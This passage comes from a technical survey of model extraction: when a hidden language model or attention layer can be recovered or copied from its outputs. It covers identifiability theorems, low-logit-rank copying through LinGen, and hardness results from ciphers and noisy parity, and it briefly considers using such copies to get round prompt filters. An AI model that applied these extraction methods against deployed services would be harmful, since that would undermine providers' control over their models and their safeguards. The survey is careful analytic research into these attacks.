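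The reason is the same as in the three-token example. From each prompt that ends in k, the observer learns the ratios between the entries P(k, j) for the tokens j in that prompt. If the graph is connected, the observer can combine these ratios to find the ratio between any two entries in the row, and the entries are then determined because they sum to 1. If the graph falls into two pieces, doubling every entry in one piece and rescaling the row to sum to 1 gives a different row that predicts the same replies to every prompt. Connectivity therefore plays the same role for prompts as the spanning condition does for the states of a linear system.

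In ordinary self-attention, the graph is connected as long as each token appears in at least one prompt that ends in k, because every such prompt also contains k, which links the other tokens together. This does not hold in cross-attention, a variant that does not include the last token among those it compares. If some prompts that end in token 1 contain only tokens 2 and 3 before it, and the others contain only tokens 4 and 5, the observer can find the ratio within each pair but not the ratio between the pairs.

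Covering a realistic vocabulary of 32,000 tokens in this way, with prompts 1,000 tokens long, takes at least 33 prompts for each last token, or about a million in total. Each prompt also needs many repetitions.

The negative log-likelihood is convex, so every local minimum is a global one, and Ildiz and colleagues prove that gradient descent from zero converges to the true W when the prompts meet the condition. With n independent pairs of a prompt and a sampled token, the squared error in W is at most of order K²/n, up to a logarithmic factor. K² is roughly the number of effective parameters, about a billion for a vocabulary of 32,000. The bound applies only when n exceeds K² times an unspecified constant that depends on the true weights and the prompts.

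### A single run that feeds on itself

So far, each reply has been a single token that is not fed back into the layer. Ildiz and colleagues also study a chained run, in which the observer submits one prompt and the layer appends each sampled token to the text. This layer can only repeat tokens already in the text, so the starting prompt must include the entire vocabulary.

With such a prompt, every token appears infinitely often with probability 1. A token that has appeared at least once makes up at least 1/t of a text of length t, so its chance of being next is at least some constant divided by t. The sum of 1/t over all steps is infinite, so the Borel–Cantelli lemma implies that the token returns infinitely often.

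However, the returns can become very rare. Take two tokens, and let the base probability of token 2 be p, less than one half, whichever token came last. If token 2 fills S of the L positions so far, its chance of being next is

p·S / (p·S + (1 − p)·(L − S)),

which is close to p/(1 − p) times S/L when S is much smaller than L. To keep its share of the text, token 2 would need a chance of S/L. Its actual chance is lower by the factor p/(1 − p), so its share shrinks, which lowers its chance further. The number of occurrences grows roughly as t^(p/(1−p)), and the share decays as t^(−q), with q = 1 − p/(1 − p).

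Ignoring constant factors, token 2 appears about a hundred times in the first million tokens if p = 0.25 (q = 2/3), and about ten thousand times if p = 0.4 (q = 1/3). The published derivation of this decay uses approximations, but the exponent is correct. The two-token model is a Pólya-type urn with unequal weights, whose growth rates are known exactly.

To recover token 2's row of P, the observer must see token 2 follow itself infinitely often, not just appear infinitely often. Ildiz and colleagues estimate that the chance of drawing token 2 at step t is roughly t^(−q), and that the chance of another token 2 coming next is also of order t^(−q). The pair therefore has probability of order t^(−2q). The sum of these probabilities over all steps is finite if q is greater than 1/2, which corresponds to p below 1/3. In that case the pair should occur only finitely often, and the observer could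 not recover P(2, 2) even from an infinite run.

If the probability were exactly t^(−2q), the expected number of pairs for p = 0.25 would be about 3.6 over the infinite run. For p = 0.4 it would be about 300 in the first million steps and would keep growing.

This part of the argument is not a proof, as Ildiz and colleagues acknowledge, because it treats an average share as the actual share in every run. They also wrongly count p = 1/3 among the finite cases. When p = 1/3, q is 1/2 and the probability is of order 1/t. The integral of 1/t diverges, so by the same reasoning there should be infinitely many pairs, with their number growing like log t. Their simulations fit this corrected threshold, since the number of pairs grew faster than log t when p was above 1/3 and more slowly when it was below.

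In a simulation with six tokens, one token came to dominate the text within 500 steps. When Ildiz and colleagues prevented tokens from following themselves, two tokens dominated instead. They compare this collapse to the repetitive text that some language models produce. In their example, GPT-2 is asked what a large language model is and ends up repeating one sentence. GPT-2 may repeat itself for a different reason, since it has many layers and can produce tokens that are not in its prompt.

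In the linear chain, the noise stayed equally strong throughout the run and helped the observer separate the parameters. Here the randomness fades as the run goes on, because one outcome becomes almost certain.

*Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* (2026) analyzes transformers of any depth in the limit of long contexts. In that limit, the final internal vector depends only on the current token, and the generated text approaches an ordinary Markov chain. Adding layers can make the transition table more complicated, but the next token still depends only on the current one. For a vocabulary of K tokens, the table has K(K − 1) free entries, so the late part of one run can reveal at most that many numbers, however many weights the model has.

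### Learning from many runs

An observer can avoid the late part of a run by starting a new one. Tu and colleagues showed that, for linear systems, many runs of moderate length can be as informative as independent data. *Nearly Instance-Optimal Parameter Recovery from Many Trajectories via Hellinger Localization* (Shekhtman, Zhou and colleagues, October 2025) extends such results to a much wider class of models, including a form of attention.

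Older general methods waste much of the data. One treats each run as a single data point, so its guaranteed error improves with the number of runs m but not with their length T. Another requires each run to mix, which means that the influence of its past fades until distant parts of the run are almost independent. The effective sample size is then m·T divided by the time this takes. Many processes, such as conversations, don't mix in this way.

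The new method also begins by treating each run as one data point, but it then extracts the information within the run. It uses the Hellinger distance, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. For discrete distributions p and q, the squared distance is Σ (√p − √q)², which is 0 when the distributions are identical and 2 when they have no outcome in common.

1. The observer fits the parameters by maximum likelihood. Because the runs are independent of each other, standard theory bounds the squared Hellinger distance between the fitted and the true distribution over entire runs. The bound is of order 1/m, multiplied by a factor that depends mainly on the number of parameters.
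2. Close to the true parameters, the squared Hellinger distance is approximately one quarter of the squared parameter error times the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the probabilities respond to a small change in the parameters. (With several parameters, the Fisher information is a matrix that weights the errors in different directions.)
3. The Fisher information of a run is the sum of the contributions from its steps. If every step keeps adding information, the total grows in proportion to T.
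4. T times the squared error is therefore at most of order 1/m, which means that the squared error is at most of order 1/(m·T).

Coin tosses illustrate the second step. For coins with heads probabilities 0.5 and 0.6, the squared Hellinger distance for one toss is 0.0101. The Fisher information of a fair coin is 1/(0.5 × 0.5) = 4, so the approximation gives ¼ × 4 × 0.1² = 0.0100. For a run of T tosses, the Fisher information is 4T, so the same Hellinger distance between runs corresponds to a much smaller difference between the coins' heads probabilities.

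The approximation is good only near the true parameters. Most of the proof shows how many runs are enough to bring the estimate into that region. This step is the "localization" in the method's name.

Shekhtman and colleagues demonstrate the method on a two-state chain that stays in its current state with probability θ and switches with probability 1 − θ. The Fisher information of a run of T states is (T − 1)/(θ(1 − θ)). With θ = 0.9 and a hundred runs of 101 states, the typical error is about 0.003. A guarantee based only on the number of runs would be about ten times weaker. When θ is close to 1, the chain mixes slowly because it stays in one state for a long time, but each step still provides information about θ. Even in this example, the method needs more runs to reach the fast rate than a direct count of the switches would.

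### What the method proves for attention

The attention layer in the 2025 theorem uses its scores directly, without applying softmax to them, and is therefore called linear attention. Let x(t) be the embedding of the latest token and x(0), …, x(t−1) the embeddings of the earlier ones. The layer computes

logits = C·(1/t)·Σ x(i)·(x(i)ᵀ·W·x(t)),

where the sum runs over the earlier tokens and C is a known output matrix. It then applies softmax to these logits and samples the next token, which joins the text. One token's logit stays fixed at zero, because softmax would otherwise hide a constant shift. Each run starts from two randomly drawn tokens, and everything after them is the layer's own output.

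Shekhtman and colleagues prove that, with enough sufficiently long runs, the squared error in W, weighted by the Fisher information per step, is at most of order d²/(m·T), up to logarithmic factors. W has d² entries, so the bound is essentially the number of parameters divided by the total number of generated tokens. In the 2024 bound, the sample size is the number of prompts, since each prompt yields a single sampled token. Under the 2025 bound, a hundred runs of a thousand tokens provide about a hundred thousand samples.

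Long runs remain useful because this layer's final softmax gives every token a positive probability, whether or not it has appeared. The 2024 layer collapses because a token's probability there is proportional to its share of the text and can shrink toward zero. Here, if W has size at most R and no embedding is longer than 1, every token's probability is at least exp(−2R‖C‖)/K, where ‖C‖ is the largest factor by which C can stretch a vector. Without the division by t in the formula, the logits could grow with the length of the text and push some probabilities toward zero. With the lower bound, every part of W keeps influencing the output, and the Fisher information grows in proportion to T.

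The theorem also allows the embedding length to be much smaller than the vocabulary size, as it is in real models. Shekhtman and colleagues cite Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and embeddings of length 4,096. For that model, the 2024 theorem would require embeddings of length at least 128,000.

The constants are far too large for practical use. The required number of runs grows as d²·K⁸ and exponentially in R, and for a vocabulary of 32,000, K⁸ alone is about 10³⁶. Shekhtman and colleagues expect a better analysis to reduce the dependence on K and R, though they consider the dependence on d, m and T correct. The theorem therefore establishes how the error shrinks once there is enough data, but gives no realistic estimate of the amount needed.

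The 2024 bound also includes a constant that could be large. The proof uses a number α, which measures how sharply the likelihood falls off around the true weights, and shows only that α is positive. According to Shekhtman and colleagues, the 2024 bound on squared error grows as 1/α⁴, whereas their own bound grows as 1/α for the corresponding quantity. If α were 0.1, these factors would be 10,000 and 10.

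### Assumptions that real models break

Both theorems assume that the observer knows the embeddings and the output matrix, which a company that keeps its model private normally keeps secret too. The observer has to find only W, the product of the query and key matrices, and not the two matrices separately. An observer with value queries could recover a comparable matrix product in far fewer steps.

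Both theorems also assume that the value matrix is the identity, which doesn't hold in real models. A trained model has many heads, each with a different value matrix, and this makes its parameters ambiguous in new ways. In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026) study sequences in which several groups of earlier positions influence the next token, each through its own matrix. They point out that different groupings and matrices can define the same process. For example, if one head attends only to the last token, another attends only to the token before it, and both apply the matrix A, their combined output equals that of one head that averages the two tokens and applies 2A. Swapping whole heads also leaves the output unchanged.

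When Yüksel and colleagues trained transformers on such sequences, the heads consistently learned to attend to separate groups of positions, although other solutions would have fitted the data equally well. An observer who trains a copy of a hidden model might therefore get a similar internal structure, but matching outputs would not prove that the structures are similar.

The easy computation in the 2024 theorem doesn't carry over to fuller models either. In *Attention with Markov*, Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024) studied a one-layer transformer with a feed-forward network and a connection that bypasses the attention. They trained it on sequences of zeros and ones from a Markov chain. When the embedding and output weights were tied, the training loss could have bad local minima. In one experiment, the correct probability of a 1 after a 0 was 0.5, but the trained model predicted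 about 0.38, the overall frequency of ones, as if the current symbol had no effect. Without tying, training found the correct answer. In the simpler layer of Ildiz and colleagues, by contrast, a strict form of tying makes the problem convex.

Real models also use word order. Ildiz and colleagues extend their formula to include position information for prompts of one fixed length, if the position vectors don't directly affect the output layer. They expect similar arguments to extend their recovery results to this case but don't work out the proofs. Shekhtman and colleagues wrote in 2025 that a full theoretical analysis of transformers with many layers was out of reach, which is why they and others study single layers.

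Both theorems also assume that the observer sees tokens drawn from the layer's own probabilities. A service that samples only from the most likely tokens breaks this assumption. A token below the cutoff never appears in reply to a given prompt, however often the observer repeats it, so the replies show only that the token's probability was too low for it to be included.

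## Learning a language model's output distribution through its low rank

The theorems on attention layers assume that the observer knows the layer's design and most of its parts. An observer who wants only a functional copy can drop that assumption and treat the model as a probability distribution over texts, regardless of the network that computes it. There are too many texts to list the probability of each, but if the distribution has enough structure, the model's answers to a limited number of prompts determine its answers to all the others, though the weights remain unknown.

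### Choosing how a text begins

This approach began with hidden Markov models, a much older kind of language model. A hidden Markov model moves at random among S hidden states and emits one token from each, and the observer sees only the tokens. Most theorists believe that no efficient method can learn every such model from ordinary samples, because some of them encode a hard problem called noisy parity.

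*Learning Hidden Markov Models Using Conditional Samples* (Kakade, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2023) also allows the observer to make conditional queries. In each query, the observer chooses the first tokens of a text, and the model continues it at random up to a fixed length T. A customer does much the same when submitting the start of a text to a language model and reading the continuation.

They measure the copy's accuracy by total variation distance. This is half the sum of |p − q| over all texts, where p is a text's probability under the model and q its probability under the copy. If the distance is 0.01, any kind of text that makes up 30 percent of the model's output makes up between 29 and 31 percent of the copy's. The measure gives little weight to rare prompts. If only one text in a thousand begins with a certain prompt, a copy at distance 0.01 can still be entirely wrong about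 what follows that prompt.

Kakade and colleagues proved, for a vocabulary of two tokens, that an observer who can query the exact probability of any continuation can learn every hidden Markov model in polynomial time. When the observer sees only sampled continuations, the running time of their method also depends on a property they call fidelity, which is extremely small for some models. They left open whether sampled continuations are enough in every case. Their methods for exact probabilities and for samples both extend Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm, which learns a finite automaton by querying whether chosen strings belong to its language.

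### A basis of pasts

Liu and Moitra (2024), in *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, showed that sampled continuations are enough. Imagine a table with a row for every possible past h of a given length and a column for every possible future f. Each entry is Pr[f | h], the probability that the model continues h with f. In a hidden Markov model, the past affects the future only through the hidden state, so

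Pr[f | h] = Σ Pr[state s | h] · Pr[f | state s],

where the sum runs over the S states. The table is therefore the product of a matrix with S columns and a matrix with S rows, and its rank is at most S. The theorem covers any distribution whose tables have rank at most S, whether or not it comes from a hidden Markov model. The number of queries and the running time grow polynomially with S, T, the size of the vocabulary and 1/η. With probability at least 1 − η, the copy is within total variation distance η of the model.

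Since the rank is S, the observer needs only S pasts of each length whose rows span all the others. The choice of pasts matters because the observer knows their rows only approximately. For example, in a model with two hidden states, suppose the first state has probability 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4 after three different pasts. If the observer stores the second and third rows, the first row is 5 times the second minus 4 times the third, so errors of 0.01 in the stored rows can grow to 0.09. The errors don't grow if the observer stores the first and third rows instead, because the second is 0.2 times the first plus 0.8 times the third.

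The better pair is a barycentric spanner, a set of rows such that every other row is a linear combination of them with coefficients between −1 and 1. Such a set always exists because the observer can pick the S rows that enclose the largest volume. Each coefficient's absolute value is then the volume enclosed by another set of S rows divided by this largest volume, so it cannot exceed 1.

The copy then generates text as follows:

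1. It represents the row of the current text as a weighted sum of the basis rows for that length.
2. It combines the next-token probabilities of the basis pasts with the same weights, and draws a token.
3. It appends this token to every basis past and adjusts the weights according to how likely each past made the token.
4. It rewrites the resulting rows in terms of the basis for texts one token longer, using coefficients that the observer estimated in advance.

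The last step multiplies the weights by a matrix, and repeated multiplication can make errors grow exponentially. An error that doubles at each token grows by a factor of about 10³⁰ over a hundred tokens.

Liu and Moitra prevent this by replacing the estimate after each step with the closest distribution that the basis rows can produce with bounded weights. They measure closeness by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(p/q) over outcomes drawn from p. The true row is approximately in the permitted set, and this projection never increases the KL divergence from any distribution in the set. Total variation distance lacks this property. With the correction, new errors add up along the text instead of multiplying, but the copy has to solve an optimization problem for every token it generates.

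### From probabilities to logits

Low rank in this sense describes modern language models poorly. Suppose a model writes 20 random bits and then repeats them. Each of the 2²⁰ possible pasts determines a different future, so the probability table has rank 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) point out in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* that ordinary prompts behave similarly. Different pasts lead to almost completely different futures, so their rows barely overlap and none is a linear combination of the others.

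Two months earlier, in October 2025, the same three researchers had proposed using logits instead. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) defines a logit matrix with a row for each past h and a column for each pair of a future f and a next token z. The entry is the logit of z after the joined text h + f. The researchers shift the logits after each text to average zero, which removes an additive constant that doesn't affect the softmax output. The logit rank is the largest rank of any such matrix, over all choices of pasts and futures. A logit rank of 21 is enough to approximate the model that repeats 20 bits as closely as desired, because it needs only one coordinate for each remembered bit and one that stays constant.

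For a smaller example, let the vocabulary be a and b, and let the model keep a single number s, which starts at 0. After each token, the model halves s, then adds 1 if the token was a or subtracts 1 if it was b. The next-token logits are s for a and −s for b. The table below lists the logits of a.

| Past | No future | Future a | Future b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| a | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
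| b | −1 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| ab | −0.5 | 0.75 | −1.25 |

The entry for past a and future b equals the entry for past ab and no future, since the model has read ab in both cases. Each entry therefore depends only on the joined text, which makes the table a Hankel matrix. In the Hankel matrix of a linear system, an entry similarly depends only on the total number of steps between the pulse and the output.

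The table has rank 2. The row for b is twice the empty row minus the row for a, and the row for ab is 1.5 times the empty row minus half the row for a. Adding more pasts and futures doesn't raise the rank, because a future of k tokens divides the past's value of s by 2ᵏ and adds an amount that doesn't depend on the past.

An observer who knows these relations can predict logits without querying the model for them. For example, the logit after bab can be computed from two texts that begin with a. With b as the past and ab as the future, it is twice the logit after ab minus the logit after aab, or 2·(−0.5) − (−0.25) = −0.75. The model's own rule gives the same value, as s goes from 0 to −1, then 0.5, then −0.75.

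### Measurements on trained models

Golowich and colleagues tested whether real models come close to this structure. They measured OLMo models of 1 and 7 billion parameters, Llama and Gemma models of about 1 billion, and Mamba, a 1.4-billion-parameter model that is not a transformer. They took the pasts and futures from fragments of Wikipedia articles and, for the smaller OLMo model, also from scientific papers, code, mathematics and general web text. With 10,000 pasts, 10,000 futures and a vocabulary of about 100,000, the full matrix would have about 10¹³ entries, so they kept only the 50 most likely next tokens for each future.

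They first measured how quickly the singular values decrease. The i-th largest was roughly proportional to i^(−α), with α slightly above 1/2 for most of the matrices from trained models, and 0.536 for the larger OLMo model. The value 1/2 is a threshold because the sum of the squared singular values, which scale as i^(−2α), converges only if α is greater than 1/2. Above the threshold, a fixed rank achieves a given relative accuracy however large the matrix becomes, while below it the necessary rank grows in proportion to the matrix's size. An untrained OLMo model had α = 0.374, so the structure comes from training and not from the architecture alone.

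The fitted exponent, α = 0.536, is only slightly above the threshold. At this value, the error of a rank-r approximation to a very large matrix shrinks as r^(−0.036), so halving the error would take a rank about 230 million times higher. Golowich and colleagues note that the fitted exponent tends to fall slightly as the sets of pasts and futures grow. Their conclusion that a constant rank would suffice for all possible texts is therefore an extrapolation, and a small drop in the exponent could overturn it.

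The second method measured how low-rank approximation affects the model's predictions. It replaced the matrix with approximations of rank 5 to 500, turned the entries back into probabilities, and computed the average KL divergence from the original. The divergence fell as a power of the rank, and the curve stayed nearly the same when the matrix had up to 16 times fewer entries. A matrix of independent random numbers would behave differently, since its singular values are all of similar size. The limited rank of single-step logits doesn't explain the result, because it places no useful limit on the rank when futures are longer than one step.

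Golowich and colleagues repeated the test in December with a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and found that the average absolute error in the logits decreased roughly as d^(−0.1), where d is the rank. Multiplying the rank by ten therefore removed only about a fifth of the error. Trained models are thus close to low rank in that a few hundred directions capture much of the matrix, but many weaker directions remain.

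### Answering one prompt with outputs from others

In the two-token example, the observer predicted one text's logits from those of other texts. Golowich and colleagues turned this into a text generation method called LinGen. They first express the target prompt's row as a weighted sum of the rows of many other pasts. To generate each token, they append the tokens produced so far to each of those pasts, get the model's next-token logits, combine them with the same weights, apply softmax and draw a token. The model never receives the target prompt during generation.

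They tried this on the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model with 50 target prompts from Wikipedia, 40,000 other pasts and 10,000 futures for estimating the weights. They generated five 15-token continuations for each prompt. In one version, the other pasts came from unrelated Wikipedia passages. In another, they shuffled the tokens among all the pasts, and separately among all the futures, so that both became nonsense.

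One target prompt began a description of a radio station in Stuart, Oklahoma. With the nonsense pasts, one continuation described the station as "locally owned by Quad Cities Radio" and named Educational Insights as the company that maintained it. A less grammatical one called it "a 24/7 transmitter reports that broadcasts to Tulsa". Both clearly use information from the target prompt, which the model was not given while generating them.

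LinGen's average KL divergence from the model over the 15 tokens was lower than that of three alternatives. This was true even with nonsense pasts, although unrelated Wikipedia passages worked better than nonsense. The alternatives were the same model reading only the last five tokens, the model at an earlier stage of its training, and a method that estimated the weights from single-step logits alone. The single-step method did well on the first token but much worse afterward, so the longer futures contain information that the next token doesn't.

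LinGen is not yet a practical way to copy a model or to get around a filter that blocks certain prompts. Each generated token requires 40,000 calls to the model, and estimating the weights required submitting the target prompt thousands of times with different futures after it. Golowich and colleagues expect that an observer could estimate the weights on a different model instead, because the relations between pasts were similar across the models they measured. They did not test whether this works.

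### A linear system that switches with each token

A model with low logit rank is equivalent to a simple recurrent network. In an input-switched affine network, or ISAN, the state x is a list of d numbers, and each token z has its own matrix A(z). The network computes

x(t) = A(z(t))·x(t−1), logits = B·x(t).

An input-switched affine network draws the next token by softmax and uses that token to select the matrix that next updates its state. For a fixed sequence of tokens, the network is a linear dynamical system. "Affine" refers to a constant that the network may add at each step, which is equivalent to giving the state an extra coordinate that always equals 1. Jakob Foerster and colleagues proposed the design in 2017 as a network that people could interpret more easily.

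Golowich and colleagues prove that a model over texts of length T has logit rank at most d, for pasts of every length, if and only if an ISAN with d state coordinates produces the same distribution. This ISAN's matrices may differ from one position to the next. An ISAN with the same matrices at every position can produce the same distribution with T·d state coordinates.

One direction of the proof shows that an ISAN's logit matrix has rank at most d. The past determines the state, and any given future multiplies the state by a fixed product of matrices, so the logit matrix is the product of a matrix with d columns and a matrix with d rows.

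The other direction constructs a network from the table, as the two-token model shows. The empty row and the row for a form a basis, and the state (u, v) represents u times the first plus v times the second. The empty text has state (1, 0). Appending a turns the first basis row into the row for a, which is (0, 1), and the second into the row for aa, which is (−0.5, 1.5). Appending b turns the basis rows into (2, −1) and (1.5, −0.5). The current logit of a is v, because the "no future" entries of the two basis rows are 0 and 1.

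Reading bab takes the state from (1, 0) to (2, −1), then (0.5, 0.5), then (1.75, −0.75). The values of v are the correct logits, −1, 0.5 and −0.75. These matrices don't resemble the original rule of halving s and adding or subtracting 1, but they give the same output for every text. As with the Ho-Kalman procedure, the observer recovers the system only up to a change of basis. If the hidden model is a transformer, the matrices also don't determine its attention heads or layers.

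### The December 2025 theorem

The October paper also gives a polynomial-time algorithm for learning models whose logit rank is exactly d. Golowich and colleagues extended it in December to models that are only approximately low rank. The observer has a logit oracle, which accepts any text and returns the log probability of each token in the vocabulary coming next.

The algorithm keeps a list of test futures for each position in the text and improves the lists by trial and error:

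1. It samples many texts from the model, cuts them off at each position, and chooses a barycentric spanner of the resulting pasts, comparing their logits only on the listed futures.
2. It samples new texts and searches for weights that express each of their beginnings in terms of the basis pasts, consistently from one position to the next.
3. It checks whether these weights also predict the logits for futures that are not on the lists.
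4. If a prediction fails, it adds the future that exposed the error and starts again. If all predictions succeed, it stops.

Each failure reveals a direction that the listed futures did not cover in a d-dimensional space. This can happen only d times per position, up to logarithmic factors, so the algorithm must finish.

To control growing errors, Golowich and colleagues solve a linear program that finds the weights for all positions together and keeps each weight between −2 and 2. Liu and Moitra's correction doesn't work here because turning combined logits into probabilities requires exponentials, which make the optimization problem non-convex. The finished copy solves a similar linear program for every token it generates, but no longer needs the original model.

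The theorem guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, a copy within total variation distance ε of the model. With K tokens in the vocabulary, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the number of queries is

T¹³·d⁴·K⁴ / ε⁴,

and the running time is polynomial in this number. For texts of 100 tokens, a rank of 1,000, a vocabulary of 32,000 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 10⁶⁰ queries. A related theorem, for the case where every answer the algorithm receives is almost exactly consistent with low rank, replaces K⁴ with K. That still leaves about 3 × 10⁴⁶.

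The assumption about the model is even less realistic. The average error of the low-rank approximation must be at most about ε⁹/(T³¹·d^9.5·K⁴), which is less than 10⁻¹¹⁷ in the same example. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic has about seven significant digits, so rounding alone would violate the condition. A higher rank doesn't help, because the measured error falls only as d^(−0.1) while the permitted error falls as d^(−9.5). No language model measured so far satisfies the theorem's conditions. Golowich and colleagues acknowledge this gap, but still describe the result as the first complete learning guarantee for a model that plausibly captures modern language models. That description fits the kind of structure they assume better than the accuracy they require.

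In one experiment, a simplified version of the algorithm produced a copy of TinyStories-8M, a model with 8 million parameters that writes children's stories. With a rank of 4,000, the copy continued a story about a baby bear with "He was very upset, but he still soundly looked down the newspaper". Samples like this show that the method can produce mostly readable text from a very small model, but they don't measure how closely the copy matches the original.

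Commercial APIs do not return the full list of log probabilities that the algorithm needs at each query. In principle, an observer can estimate the list by sampling the next token many times. If the logits, shifted to average zero, all lie between −λ and λ, estimating them all to within an error of ε takes on the order of e^(2λ)·K/ε² samples for each text. With λ = 10, K = 32,000 and ε = 0.1, this is about 10¹⁵ samples. Raising the temperature to 10 compresses the logits to between −1 and 1, which makes rare tokens much more common. The observer must then estimate the compressed logits ten times more precisely, but the total still falls to about 2 × 10⁹ samples per text, if the service permits such a high temperature. It is an open problem whether samples at the normal temperature are enough to learn every model of low logit rank in polynomial time.

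## Why parameters can be determined and still out of reach

The algorithm of Golowich and colleagues runs in polynomial time because the observer can query logits and the model has low logit rank. Without such advantages, an observer may have enough outputs to determine every parameter but no practical way to compute them. Sometimes the calculation is too hard. In other cases part of the chain is missing, because the observer sees the model's final answer but not the steps before it.

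### Two generators with known starting points

A linear congruential generator, an old method of producing random-looking numbers, follows the rule

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + c mod m,

where "mod m" means taking the remainder after division by m. Suppose the observer knows that m = 101 and sees the outputs 5, 38, 67, 68.

Subtracting each equation from the next removes c, so each difference between successive outputs equals a times the previous difference, up to a multiple of 101. The differences are 33, 29 and 1, so 29·a must leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 101. Euclid's algorithm takes two divisions, 101 = 3·29 + 14 and 29 = 2·14 + 1. Combining them gives 1 = 29 − 2·14 = 7·29 − 2·101, so a = 7. The step from 5 to 38 then gives c = 38 − 35 = 3. As a check, 7·67 + 3 = 472, which is 4·101 + 68.

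Larger numbers hardly slow this down. With a modulus of 128 bits, or about 39 decimal digits, Euclid's algorithm needs fewer than two hundred divisions. Hiding the modulus adds little protection. 29² − 33·1 = 808 is a multiple of 101, and a few more outputs usually give enough such multiples that their greatest common divisor is the modulus.

A block cipher in output feedback mode also starts from a known value and feeds each output back as the next input:

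x(t+1) = E(x(t); K).

The cipher E is a public procedure that scrambles a block of bits using a secret key K. The sender encrypts a message by combining it with the resulting blocks, so an observer who knows the message and its encrypted form can work out the blocks. In AES-128, a widely used cipher, the key and each block are 128 bits long.

Two output blocks almost certainly determine the key. There are 2¹²⁸ keys, and a wrong one reproduces a given block with probability about 2⁻¹²⁸. So on average, about one wrong key matches the first block by chance. The expected number of wrong keys that match both blocks is about 2⁻¹²⁸, or 3 × 10⁻³⁹.

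Finding the key by trying every possibility would take about eleven trillion years on a computer that tested a billion billion keys per second. Decades of public analysis have not produced a fast shortcut, though nobody has proved that one is impossible. Building a functional copy is also infeasible, because without the key the outputs of a secure cipher look random, and the blocks already seen don't help predict the next.

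### Ciphers inside neural networks

A neural network can compute such a cipher. If u and v are bits, ReLU(u + v − 1) equals 1 only when both are 1, and u + v − 2·ReLU(u + v − 1) equals 1 only when exactly one of them is. Networks can build every other logical operation from these two and fixed constants. If the key is part of the weights, recovering the weights also recovers the key. Any efficient method that could recover the effective parameters of every neural network from its outputs on ordinary bits would therefore also break the cipher.

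However, a network also accepts inputs that are not bits. The second formula turns 0.3 and 0.4 into 0.7, a value that never occurs when a cipher runs on bits. Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues show in *Deep Neural Cryptography* (2026) that such inputs break the natural ways of writing block ciphers as ReLU networks. Their attack takes time proportional to the size of the problem, and it succeeded in every test on the full AES-128.

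Gerault and colleagues also construct a protected version and prove it secure. It adds a constant number of layers and a linear number of neurons. Real computers round their numbers, however, and *Cryptanalysis of Deep Neural Cryptography* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports an attack on the protected AES network that exploits floating-point arithmetic. It remains open whether the construction as a whole can have a security guarantee at finite precision.

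These attacks require value queries, which customers of a language model cannot make.

### Noisy parity

Some models are hard to learn from random samples but easy to learn from chosen inputs. In the noisy parity problem, for example, a model might output 100 random bits and then one more, which depends on a secret subset of the 100 positions. If an odd number of those positions hold a 1, the last bit is 1 with probability 0.9. Otherwise, it is 0 with probability 0.9.

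Without the noise, each sample would give one equation about the subset, and the observer could solve the equations by elimination, as with ordinary linear equations. But elimination adds many equations together, and their errors accumulate. With 10 percent noise, a sum of ten equations is correct only about 55 percent of the time, and a sum of fifty is barely better than a coin toss.

The data still determine the subset. The true subset predicts about 90 percent of the last bits correctly, while any given wrong one predicts about half. With 500 samples, almost certainly none of the roughly 10³⁰ wrong subsets would predict as well as the true one. But checking them one by one is impractical, and most theorists believe that no method runs in time polynomial in the number of positions.

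The model is very simple. It can keep a running sign that starts at +1 and flips whenever it writes a 1 in a secret position. The sign determines the order of the final logits, 1.1 and −1.1, which softmax turns into probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Golowich and colleagues point out that even models of logit rank 2 can express noisy parity. Low logit rank alone is therefore not enough for efficient learning from samples.

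An observer who chooses the first 100 bits can find the subset easily. If a text has a single 1 and 99 zeros, the next bit is usually 1 only when the position of that 1 is in the subset. Trying each of the 100 such texts a few dozen times almost certainly identifies the subset. Choosing inputs doesn't help against a secure cipher, because designers build it to withstand chosen blocks.

### An NP-hardness result for attention weights

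In *Optimality and NP-Hardness of Transformers in Learning Markovian Dynamical Functions*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2025) state a hardness theorem about transformer parameters, though their setting differs from that of an observer facing a hidden model. They study one layer of linear attention that reads several binary sequences, all following the same Markov chain, and has to predict the missing last symbol of the final sequence.

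If the sequences have length d + 1, the weights that matter are a vector b with d + 1 entries and a matrix A with d + 1 rows and d columns. They affect the output only through combinations such as b(1)·A(2,1) + b(2)·A(1,1). Ding and colleagues treat each combination as a separate variable. With d = 10, this replaces 121 weights with 660 variables. The prediction is linear in the new variables, so the average squared error is strictly convex and has a single minimum. Ding and colleagues give a formula for it.

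The theorem states that finding weights b and A that produce the values of the combinations at the minimum is NP-hard as d grows. For d = 1, there is an explicit solution. For longer sequences, there may be no such weights, because the new variables can take values that no actual layer can produce.

An observer of a real hidden layer has an easier task, since its combinations do come from actual weights. Take d = 1, b = (1, 2) and A = (3, 4). The combinations are 3, 10 and 8, which are the coefficients in

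(u + 2v)(3u + 4v) = 3u² + 10uv + 8v².

Factoring the polynomial recovers b and A, apart from the order of the factors and a constant that can move from one to the other. A larger layer gives one such product for each column of A. These products all share the factor b, and once b is known, the remaining equations are linear in A.

The same steps also detect when no weights solve the equations exactly, which is hard to reconcile with the theorem as stated. The proof fixes some of the variables in advance, and it may be only this more general problem that is hard. Either way, the result doesn't show that recovering a real attention layer from its outputs is hard.

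### When the observer sees only the final answer

So far, the observer has seen every output. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) examines what changes when the intermediate outputs are hidden. In its setting, a fixed rule from a known class deterministically maps the text so far to the next token. The rule runs for T steps, and the last token is the answer.

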